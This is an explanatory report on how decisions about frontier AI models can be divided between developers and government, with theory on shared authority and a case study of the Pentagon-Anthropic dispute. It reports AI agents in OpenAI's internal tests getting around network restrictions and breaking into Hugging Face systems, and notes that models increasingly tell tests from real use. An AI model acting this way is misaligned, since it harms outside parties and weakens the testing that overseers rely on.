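# Dividing authority over frontier AI between companies and government: designs, precedents and failures

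## The decisions that can be divided and the ways to divide them

Authority over frontier AI is divided when the company that builds an advanced AI model and a government body each make some of the decisions about that model. The need for such an arrangement is clearest when a company wants to sell a new model and officials object after testing it or hearing something alarming about it. Someone then has to decide whether the release goes ahead.

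Within ten weeks in 2026, first a company and then the US government restricted access to frontier AI models. In April Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, decided on its own to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, from general release. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that no regulator could have demanded this and no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model. In June the Department of Commerce imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take two models offline. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that neither companies nor governments were likely to accept the other's sole authority. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios that a good middle ground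 would give full control to neither, a description that fits many quite different arrangements.

### Frontier models, developers and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" to mean that a model can perform a wide variety of tasks. Because the frontier moves, someone has to decide which models a rule about frontier models covers, and making that decision is itself a valuable power. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gives this power to the director of the National Security Agency, who uses a classified test of a model's hacking ability.

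The developer is the company that trains a frontier model and holds its weights. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in the United States, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also build frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The other party is a public authority, which may be an agency, a ministry or a task force.

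Weights are the numbers in a trained model that define how it behaves (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can change the terms of use, cut off a customer or switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, so the developer and any public authority it shares power with lose those controls.

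### The decisions

The earliest decision is whether to start a training run, and American developers make it themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) outlines an alternative, a hypothetical government-run project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all mental work. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or refuse the training of each new model.

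The next decision is whether to deploy a model internally, meaning to use it inside the company, including for AI research, before or without releasing it. Internal deployment gets less public attention than release, but Hastings-Woodhouse lists risks that include theft of the weights, misuse by the developer's own staff, and a model that speeds up AI research beyond what people can monitor. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until after an audit in July. A review that began when OpenAI announced a product would have come too late to catch the breach.

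Most proposals place the public authority at release. Toner doubts that it belongs there. She told Axios that developers have strong commercial reasons to launch fast, so any step required before a launch will be taken under pressure and may be rushed. She favors assessing the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, whether or not a launch is near.

Access is a separate decision, because a developer can release a model to some people and not others. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense institute RUSI, distinguishes a government's access, which amounts to a claim to see and assess a model before anyone else, from the access of other groups. Choosing the early customers is another decision. Anthropic and OpenAI made that choice themselves until the summer of 2026, when CNBC reported, in a story reprinted as *The Trump administration is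 now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the White House had begun to make it. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases.

Contracts usually determine what a customer with access to a model may do with it. These terms can bring a developer into conflict with a government customer, as when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

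Developers have most reason to share decisions about how to secure their models' weights with government. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without help from its own government, a company may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing its weights. But guarding the weights also puts officials in a good position to control them.

The last decision is whether to recall or shut down a model. In November 2026 California's state government proposed a power to order a model shut down if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect immediately, even if the developer challenged it in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive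 measure that removed the threat. The legislature has not enacted the proposal.

American statutes mostly give public authorities information about these decisions but leave companies to make them. In his survey *United States* (2026), Jonathan Tam found that California already requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Bills in Congress that would let officials suspend a dangerous system had not passed.

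### The main designs

Division by stage gives each party control over decisions at different points in a model's life. A developer might control training and internal deployment while an agency controls release, or the developer might control everything until an emergency, as in the California proposal. Such a system is quick because the parties rarely need to agree. Its weakness is that harm can arise at a stage controlled by the party with less reason to prevent it.

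A two-consent rule requires both parties to agree before an action is taken. A licensing agency creates such a rule for release, because the developer must want to publish the model and the agency must permit it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this kind of veto to a rocket launch, where the controllers poll every station and a single "no-go" stops the launch. Since nothing changes unless both parties agree, the rule guards against hasty release, but it would let either party keep a dangerous model running if it also applied to shutdown. A sensible law would therefore not use it for both decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for the government to have the power to block or reverse deployment when outside assessments find unacceptable risk.

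Regulators short of staff or expertise often let a company's own employees certify, on the regulator's behalf, that its product meets the rules. This is called delegated certification, and American aviation has long used it. The regulator keeps its legal power but loses much of the direct knowledge it would need to use that power well. California's plan would also reduce the staff and expertise the state needs, but licensed outside organizations would test the models and give the state their unredacted findings.

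A self-regulatory organization is a private body, funded by an industry, that makes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. American stockbrokers have one, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed one for AI. Such bodies can start before a legislature is ready to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks and only later became binding law.

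Governments can also gain authority inside a company by owning shares or holding board seats. Their influence may depend little on the size of their stake, because some shares can carry more votes than others. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, imagines ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000. If a company issued a million ordinary shares and 1,000 special ones, all earning the same profit per share, the special shares would carry half the votes but earn about 0.1% of the profits. A golden share gives a government a veto over named decisions whatever the size of its stake. Bostrom, however, wants votes and profits spread among investors around the world, partly so that many powerful people have a reason to oppose a seizure of the company. Under his proposal, the host government would keep the power to block dangerous products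 through regulation and would promise not to expropriate the owners.

In a jointly run project, a company and the state build the model together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such a partnership, led by the United States with its allies. The case for it is that a private company lacks the legitimacy to make choices affecting all of humanity, and that putting the largest training runs in one place, with several decision-makers, would make misuse harder. The paper acknowledges that the field has no consensus on the point. A single project also leaves no rival to turn to if the partners judge badly.

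The remaining design is informal pressure without a statute. Officials ask and the developer complies, because it depends on the government in other ways or fears the consequences of refusing. Two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive," according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate. Informal arrangements are fast but hard for outsiders to judge. As of October, the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's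 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

### Between private control and nationalization

All of these lie between full private control and nationalization. Under full private control, the developer makes every decision, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. Under nationalization, the state makes them all. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes splitting the companies in two, with their research run like the national laboratories and their computing run like a public water or power utility. A government could also get close to nationalization without buying anything. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders first, to take up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether courts and Congress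 would allow this is disputed.

In 2024 much of the discussion pictured nationalization as a single event, a "Manhattan Project for AI" modeled on the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. A competing account from that year introduced the term "soft nationalization". It predicted that the American government would gain control gradually, adding measures as its security worries grew. These would include reporting duties, officials stationed inside companies, board seats, approval of large training runs and limits on customers. The government would take outright ownership only as a last resort, partly because private investors had put more than a trillion dollars into the industry and the largest developers were divisions of companies too big to buy. The prediction also relied on the idea that control doesn't require ownership. A government can keep a model from a rival state, or use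 it for defense, without owning the company that made it.

Critics replied that these obstacles belong to ordinary politics, and that a government frightened enough of AI would find a way around them. That remains untested, because no government has yet been so frightened. The 2024 account has done well on the narrower question of how government control would grow. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written after the June 2026 export controls, found soft nationalization "already underway" and formal nationalization still remote. It predicts that American control will deepen in stages, from visibility (reports and tests) to conditional permission (limits on release and access) to operational integration (classified development and priority for government needs). The 2024 account imagined officials choosing levers with some deliberation, whereas the Cairo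 Review describes a process improvised in a crisis after a warning from Amazon, whose cloud business hosts AI models, set off the export controls. It argues that the Chinese state has less need to seize developers because it already steers them through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power.

A government can have extensive control over a company without owning it. The American government usually holds no shares in defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin or Boeing, Bostrom notes, but it is the main buyer of their weapons, decides who may see secret work, stations its own employees in their plants and can require them to fill its orders first.

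### Residual authority and the default rule

No law or contract foresees every dispute. What happens in the gaps depends partly on the default rule, which sets the outcome if the parties disagree or a deadline passes without a decision. Suppose a law requires a developer to give an agency each new model 30 days before release, and requires the agency to test it, but the agency has not finished by the thirtieth day. If the default is release, the developer can ship the model and the agency loses its say. If the default is delay, the agency can block the model by doing nothing, and the developer has to wait, even if the only reason is that the agency is understaffed.

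Suppose the agency clears the model on day 20, the developer trains it further on day 25, and the law does not cover altered models. Whoever has the right to decide whether the 30 days start again holds the residual authority, which is the right to decide whatever the law or contract does not settle. Because the technology changes every few months, that right may matter more than any power written into the law.

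The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), found a problem in a framework that would require a federal evaluation before release. The evaluators could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that the evaluators had enough staff to meet the deadline.

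Executive Order 14409 is looser still. It invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. It has no provision for what happens if officials dislike what they find, and it expressly does not create a mandatory license. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority. Under the order, release was the default and the developer kept any authority not assigned to the government. But ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, a power the order did not cover, and the models went offline. An agreement between a developer and a public authority divides only the powers it covers, and a government usually has others.

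### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Aircraft certification, a brokers' association and an eighteenth-century trading company have little in common on the surface. Four questions make it possible to compare them with each other and with AI:

1. Who held which decision?
2. Who prevailed when the parties disagreed?
3. What could each side see?
4. How did the arrangement end or change?

The first is about formal powers, and it needs the second because a power that exists on paper may never work in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a stop authority as only a claim if nobody has used or tested it. A long record without open conflict is also hard to interpret, because the parties may have agreed or one of them may have learned not to object.

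Each side's access to information matters because, as the same paper argues, the people who can build a product, the people who can check it and the people with the authority to stop it are usually different. An official who can veto a product but knows nothing about it must either trust the company or guess. With AI, even a full right to test may not be enough. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

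The answer to the fourth question depends on what counts as failure. Some arrangements collapse after a disaster, and others end because one party absorbs the other or the problem they addressed goes away. An arrangement can also last for decades while real power shifts from one party to the other without any change in the law.

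## Theories of why divided authority holds or breaks down

People were arguing about whether two bodies can share power long before AI. The French jurist Jean Bodin took up the question in the 1570s, during the wars between Catholics and Protestants. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin*, he was convinced that peace would return only if the ruler held absolute and indivisible power. The American constitution rests on the opposite belief. More recently, economists and political scientists have worked out in detail how shared power fails and what makes it last.

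### Whether final authority is divisible

Bodin, in *Of the Different Kinds of Commonwealth*, considered a state in which the people appoint officials, the nobles make the laws and a supreme magistrate has the last word in justice. The nobles could outlaw anything the others wished to do, while the magistrate, to whom everyone owed allegiance, could forbid people to obey anyone else. If all three used their powers fully, they would block one another, and only "an appeal to arms" could show who held final authority. When other writers cited mixed constitutions that seemed to work, Bodin looked for the party that could take back the others' powers. Consuls and senators ran Rome from day to day, but he argued that they held their powers in trust from the people, who were therefore sovereign.

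In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 as the English Civil War was ending, Thomas Hobbes blamed the war on a widespread belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons each held part of the sovereign power. He argued that "powers divided mutually destroy each other" because each power of government depends on the others. In his view, a ruler who gives up the army cannot enforce the courts' judgments, and a ruler who gives up the power to raise money cannot pay for the army.

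James Madison defended divided power in *The Federalist 51* (1788), which argued for the proposed American constitution. He wrote that the members of each part of a government should not owe their appointment or pay to the other parts. They also need legal means and personal motives to resist the other parts, so that one official's ambition checks another's. Madison did not think a veto was enough, because an official might lack the firmness to use an absolute veto on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

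A Cambridge anthology that reprints part of Bodin's *Six Books of the Commonwealth* calls his conclusion that sovereignty cannot be divided erroneous, and how long the American constitution has lasted is good evidence for that view. But American history also partly supports Bodin. The constitution did not say whether a state could leave the union, and when slaveholding states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, the two sides settled the question by war. A constitution can divide many powers for a long time and still break down over a question that it gives nobody the authority to decide.

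Every branch in Madison's design also drew its authority, directly or indirectly, from the same people. A developer answers to its owners instead, so when it resists an official, it may be protecting the public or only its profits.

### Sharing power by agreement

States sometimes agree to what political scientists call shared sovereignty, in which two bodies jointly hold powers of government over one domain. Krasner (2004), in *Sharing Sovereignty*, proposed it for collapsed and badly governed countries because he thought foreign advice and temporary international administration had both proved inadequate. In a companion article, *The Hole in the Whole*, he argued that such an arrangement lasts only if every party able to break it expects to be worse off for doing so. He called this a self-enforcing equilibrium and warned that it ends when the parties' interests or strength change enough.

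Some of Krasner's examples met the condition. In 1881 the Ottoman Empire, which could not repay its foreign loans, let a council chosen by its creditors take over several of its revenues, including the salt and tobacco monopolies. The Ottomans disliked this, but breaking the agreement would have cut them off from foreign capital. Other examples did not meet the condition. European powers made new Balkan states promise to protect minorities before recognizing them. Recognition is hard to withdraw, so governments that had little interest in minority rights could then ignore the promise. A public authority would be in the same position if it cleared a model in return for promises and the developer then published the weights.

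Krasner suggested that shared authority would last if neither party controlled enforcement. He proposed holding a poor country's oil revenue in a trust in a third country. The government and the World Bank would each appoint half the directors, a majority would have to approve every payment, and the third country's courts would hold the directors to the rules.

*Governance Delegation Agreements* (Matanock 2014) compares agreements that gave an outside body the final say with agreements that gave it a joint say. In 2003 the Solomon Islands, where militias were draining the treasury through extortion, invited in an Australian-led mission of more than 2,000 people and put it in command of policing. The homicide rate fell from 17.6 per 100,000 people in 2003 to 4.3 in 2004. Papua New Guinea, a stronger state, would accept Australian officials only as joint decision-makers, and its homicide rate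 showed no similar drop. In Guatemala a United Nations commission shared prosecutions with the national authorities. It won convictions in 7 of the 11 cases it helped prosecute, in a country that usually convicted fewer than one in ten people accused of serious crimes. But Guatemalans kept the final decision on reforms and rejected many that the commission recommended.

Matanock attributes the difference to the difficulty of coordination. Two organizations with different rules can manage a prosecution together, but restoring the rule of law requires many bodies to coordinate, and joint decision-making makes that harder. The evidence is suggestive at best. It rests mainly on three countries, and the one that gave up the most control, the Solomon Islands, was also in the worst condition and so had the most room to improve. Even there, parliament could end the outsiders' mission by majority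 vote. If the finding carries over to AI, a two-consent rule should work better for a yes-or-no decision about release than for running a joint project.

Matanock could not yet say how such agreements fare in the long run. Guatemala's agreement ended in 2019 after President Jimmy Morales, whom the commission had investigated, refused to renew its mandate. That fits Krasner's condition, since Morales by then stood to lose more by keeping the agreement than by ending it. According to *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States*, such joint ventures can perform well when local officials, foreign partners and the population want compatible things, but they usually rest on "grudging compromises".

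### Incomplete contracts and residual control

However carefully reluctant partners write their agreement, one of them will end up with authority over whatever it does not assign. Grossman and Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), called this authority "residual rights", as distinct from the "specific rights" that a contract assigns, and defined ownership as the purchase of residual rights. When one party gains these rights, the other loses them, and the loss changes how both behave.

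Who holds the residual rights, meaning the right to decide what the contract leaves open, affects investment well before any dispute. Suppose a developer could spend $60 million on a secure data center that would make a project shared with the government worth $100 million more. The contract cannot cover every later use of the building. If officials hold the residual rights, they can reopen the terms once it is built, and the developer may expect to keep only half the gain. It would then spend $60 million to get $50 million, so it does not build, even though the two parties together would have gained $40 million. Giving the residual rights to the developer solves this problem but leaves the government with less reason to invest in testers or secure networks. Grossman and Hart conclude that control should go to one party when its work gains more from having control than the other's work loses.

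Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied this theory to public services in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), with prisons as their main case. A private company that owns a prison may cut costs in any way the contract does not forbid, and it keeps the savings. A public manager needs approval for changes and gains little from them. The company therefore tries harder to improve the service and to make it cheaper. Some of its cuts, such as hiring guards with less training, do harm that no contract can fully describe. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny found the case for public control strongest where such cuts do great damage and innovation matters little.

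Frontier AI meets only half of that description. Innovation matters a great deal, but a developer that shortens its safety tests could do great damage without breaching any contract. This is an argument for dividing control so that the developer decides how to build a model and a public authority holds the residual rights over testing and release. The line between building and testing is hard to draw, though, because developers test models throughout training and change them in response to the results.

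### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, control over what happens. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is good. Neither will choose blindly, because some of the projects would be disastrous. A superior who learns enough picks the project they prefer. A superior who doesn't learn enough will accept an informed subordinate's recommendation if the two share enough interests to make it better than doing nothing.

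If *E* is the chance that the superior is informed and *e* the chance that the subordinate is, the subordinate in effect decides (1 − *E*) × *e* of all cases. Suppose an agency learns enough to judge three models in ten, while the developer understands nine in ten. The developer then decides 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of cases, although the law gives every decision to the agency. The agency decides 30%, and in the remaining 7% neither knows enough. Under delegated certification, as at Boeing, the regulator openly accepts this imbalance.

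Aghion and Tirole found that real authority moves toward the subordinate when the superior has too much to do or must decide quickly. It moves back when the superior is better informed, but subordinates who expect to be overruled have less reason to investigate. In the model, their reward for investigating is proportional to the probability that the superior remains uninformed. A developer may likewise look less hard for dangers in its own models if it expects officials to use the findings against it.

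The model assumes that the company and the official share some interests. If their interests diverge far enough, an official who knows nothing does better to refuse than to trust the company. Ignorance can therefore lead officials to ban everything as well as to approve everything.

### Veto players and deadlock

The political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. His book *Veto Players* (2002) explains when veto players can agree on a change. Suppose a law requires 30 days of testing before release, but the developer wants 10 days and the agency wants 90. A longer period would be further from what the developer wants, and a shorter one would be further from what the agency wants, so they cannot agree on any change, even if both think the law is badly written. If the law required no testing, both would prefer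 any testing period under 20 days to none.

Tsebelis uses the term "winset" for the changes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. A new player whose preferences lie between those of the existing players may have no effect on it. How far apart the players' preferences are is therefore a better guide to the risk of deadlock than the number of vetoes.

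Deadlock favors whoever prefers the status quo, so the parties have reason to fight over the default rule. Tsebelis argued that deadlock also gives judges and civil servants more independence, because politicians cannot agree to overrule them. A party that cannot change the rule may instead use a power the rule does not cover. Hobbes had noticed a related danger in mixed monarchy, where the three parties sometimes failed to agree on good laws, but more often the state ran short of money because one of them controlled the supply.

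### When a second reviewer adds nothing

Requiring two approvals can reduce the number of unsafe models approved if the reviewers make their errors independently. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and a reviewer misses 20% of the unsafe ones. Alone, this reviewer approves 20 unsafe models, or 2% of all models. If a second reviewer, equally skilled and fully independent, must also approve, that reviewer misses 20% of those 20, so only 4 unsafe models get through, or 0.4% of all models.

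That result depends on both reviewers working as hard as one would alone, and Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) gives a reason to doubt that they will. It studies a team in which people can observe what the team produces but not how hard each member works. Each member bears the whole burden of any extra effort but receives only a share of what it adds. For all of them to make the right effort, each would need to receive the full value of what their effort adds, but the shares can add up only to the whole. The same problem arises when agencies share blame. If a disaster would damage two agencies' reputations by 100 units, split equally, neither will put in 60 units of effort to prevent a loss of 50, though a single agency facing all the blame would.

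Suppose each reviewer is less careful because the other is there, and misses 45% of unsafe models instead of 20%. Both miss about 20% of them (0.45 × 0.45), so about 20 unsafe models get through, as many as with one careful reviewer. Holmström proposed bringing in an outsider who can impose penalties that add up to more than the loss. For reviewers, this would mean holding each one responsible as if it had been the only reviewer.

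Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, described other ways for backups to fail in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). One is that the safeguards share a weakness. If the second reviewer only rereads the first one's tests, it misses the same 20 models and adds nothing. If it catches half of those 20, the other 10 still get through.

People who know they have a backup may also take more risks. A developer that trusts the agency to catch any problem might submit models it would once have held back. If the unsafe share of submissions rose from 10% to 50%, two careful and independent reviewers would approve 20 unsafe models in every 1,000, again no better than the single reviewer at the start.

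An extra safeguard can create a new danger. For example, each new guard at a nuclear site is another person who might help a thief. If one guard in a hundred would help, a force of ten has nearly a 10% chance of including at least one who would. The same problem arises with model weights if every institution that shares authority also keeps a copy.

Even diligent reviewers also refuse some safe models. If each wrongly refuses 10% of them, one reviewer blocks 90 of the 900 safe models, while two independent reviewers block 171, or 19%. Adding the second reviewer therefore stops 16 more unsafe models and 81 more safe ones. That trade is good if an unsafe model could help someone cause mass deaths, but poor if it would only give bad tax advice.

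Requiring both reviewers to agree has the opposite effect when the decision is whether to shut down a running model. If each reviewer recognizes 80% of unsafe models and both must agree, they will shut down 64 of the 100 unsafe models. A single reviewer would shut down 80, and two reviewers who could each order a shutdown independently would shut down 96.

### The case for dividing authority

All these mechanisms concern the drawbacks of sharing power, but sole control has risks too. A developer that answers to nobody could hide a dangerous test result or use its best model for its own political ends. A government with sole control could use the model against its opponents. If both must consent to an action, someone in either one who wants to abuse the model must get the other's help or keep it from finding out. Madison saw a "double security" in the American system because the state and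 federal governments would check each other and each would also have internal checks. A developer with an independent safety board and an agency that answers to courts would come close to that arrangement. The protection fails if both parties want the same harmful action, such as a dangerous release that would earn the developer money and win the government public support.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made a more practical case in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid with persuasion at the base. If the company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up through warnings, fines and prosecution to revoking its license. Most dealings stay near the base because both sides know the regulator can impose the severest penalties. Within this system a company can write its own rules for the regulator to approve. The company's own inspectors enforce the rules and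 must tell the regulator if managers overrule them. This arrangement draws on company knowledge that officials lack while keeping the company subject to a penalty it cannot escape. The American nuclear industry's inspectorate, backed by a federal regulator, works in a similar way.

A regulator that works this closely with companies may come to serve them, a problem known as regulatory capture. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed to guard against it by giving public interest groups the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations and the same right to sue as the regulator. Their scheme also requires companies to believe that the regulator would impose its harshest penalty. A government that relies on a developer's models for defense will find it hard to convince anyone that it would close the developer down.

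### Signs of each mechanism in a case

Budgets, test reports, correspondence and court filings can show which mechanism was at work.

| Mechanism | Signs that it was at work | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| One party gains by breaking the agreement | A breach follows a change in money, power or leadership, and the party that broke the terms loses little | Both parties complain but comply, and each has something specific to lose |
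| Residual control | The dispute is about something the text does not mention; one party acts and the other can only protest; a party holds back investment for fear of new terms | The text covered the event and the parties followed it |
| Real authority lies with the informed party | The official decision-maker nearly always accepts the company's recommendation and relies on the company's data | The official decision-maker overrules the company on the strength of its own tests |
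| Deadlock | Both parties call a rule outdated but reject every amendment; the default outcome keeps taking effect; a party turns to powers outside the arrangement | The parties bargain and amend the rule |
| Shirking | Each body assumed that the other had checked; effort fell when the second body arrived | Each body kept up its effort and answered separately for its own errors |
| Shared blind spots | Both reviews relied on the same tests and missed the same fault | Each review found faults that the other missed |
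| Escalating penalties that work | Most disputes end in a warning; the regulator has used its heaviest penalty or come close; company inspectors report their own managers | Large companies ignore warnings and suffer nothing |

An agency that approves every model may know too little to object, may be serving the company, or may be receiving only safe models. Its response when outsiders produce evidence of a fault helps to show which explanation is right. An agency that lacked information will usually act on the evidence, while one that serves the company is more likely to explain it away. If nobody ever finds a fault, the approvals may have been right.

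## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who decides what a model is used for

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the Pentagon's work. Eight months later it designated the company a risk to national security, after a dispute over two uses of Anthropic's models that the company's terms prohibited. By the end of September 2026, two federal courts had reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's response.

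### The original terms

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. Judge Rita Lin described the terms in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for commercial customers, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive hacking, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But it had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare." The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of lethal autonomous warfare in which Claude identifies a target, determines that the conditions for an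 attack are met and launches the strike on its own.

These limits did not worry the Pentagon at first. After 18 months of vetting, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits, so it had to rely on the customer's promise to follow them. Once it had supplied a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, Anthropic could not alter the model, switch it off or see what officials asked it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it.

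### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, extending the demand made of Anthropic to all suppliers.

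Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Both sides also argued their case in public. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Lin found that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said no supplier would ever hold a veto over his department. He warned that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

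Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer," which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. OpenAI is Anthropic's competitor, so his comment is weak evidence of what the agreement achieved. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic did.

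Under an "all lawful uses" clause, only the law limits how the Pentagon can use a model. The Pentagon's own lawyers usually interpret that law first, often in secret, and a supplier that disagrees with them has no contractual grounds to object.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defense and fill them before other orders. The law could probably have put the Pentagon ahead of Anthropic's other customers for services the company already sold.

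Whether it could have removed the two limits is much less clear. The Commerce Department's regulations under the act generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that the limits were regular terms, and that a Claude retrained to serve as an autonomous weapon would be a new product. The government could have answered that it wanted the existing model without the two limits. That answer is stronger for existing models than for future ones, because forcing a company to train a model in a particular way goes well beyond giving an order priority. The act also would not have legalized surveillance that was otherwise illegal.

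Hegseth never carried out this threat, so neither court had to decide the question. Lin pointed out that his two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected officials should decide how the military uses a model. Voters choose the president who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws that bind them. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, so on this view a supplier that adds its own limits is making military policy without answering for the results. The Pentagon also argues that a commander facing an attack could not depend on getting the company's permission. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.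 Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the two limits on different grounds. On autonomous weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. A manufacturer is well placed to give that warning about its own product. On surveillance, he argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This last argument is a judgment about what the law should forbid, and Congress has a better claim than a company to make it. Until Congress does, however, an "all lawful uses" clause leaves the judgment to the officials who want to use the model.

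Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The lawsuits were about what else the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms.

### What a supply-chain-risk designation does

Congress created these designations to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Hegseth used two statutes with different definitions and routes to court.

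One, Section 3252, dates from 2010 legislation and covers the Pentagon's national security systems. It concerns the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Hegseth wrote to Anthropic that national security required him to use this power and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The legal effect was to exclude Anthropic from supplying those systems, directly or as a subcontractor.

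The other, Section 4713, comes from a 2018 law that applies to federal agencies generally. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt its use. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that, under this designation, the Pentagon ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

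Neither statute let Hegseth stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business, and the government's lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for that order. The order still did harm. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

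### Two lawsuits, two results

Challenges to a Section 4713 designation go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one there against the designation and one in California against the remaining measures.

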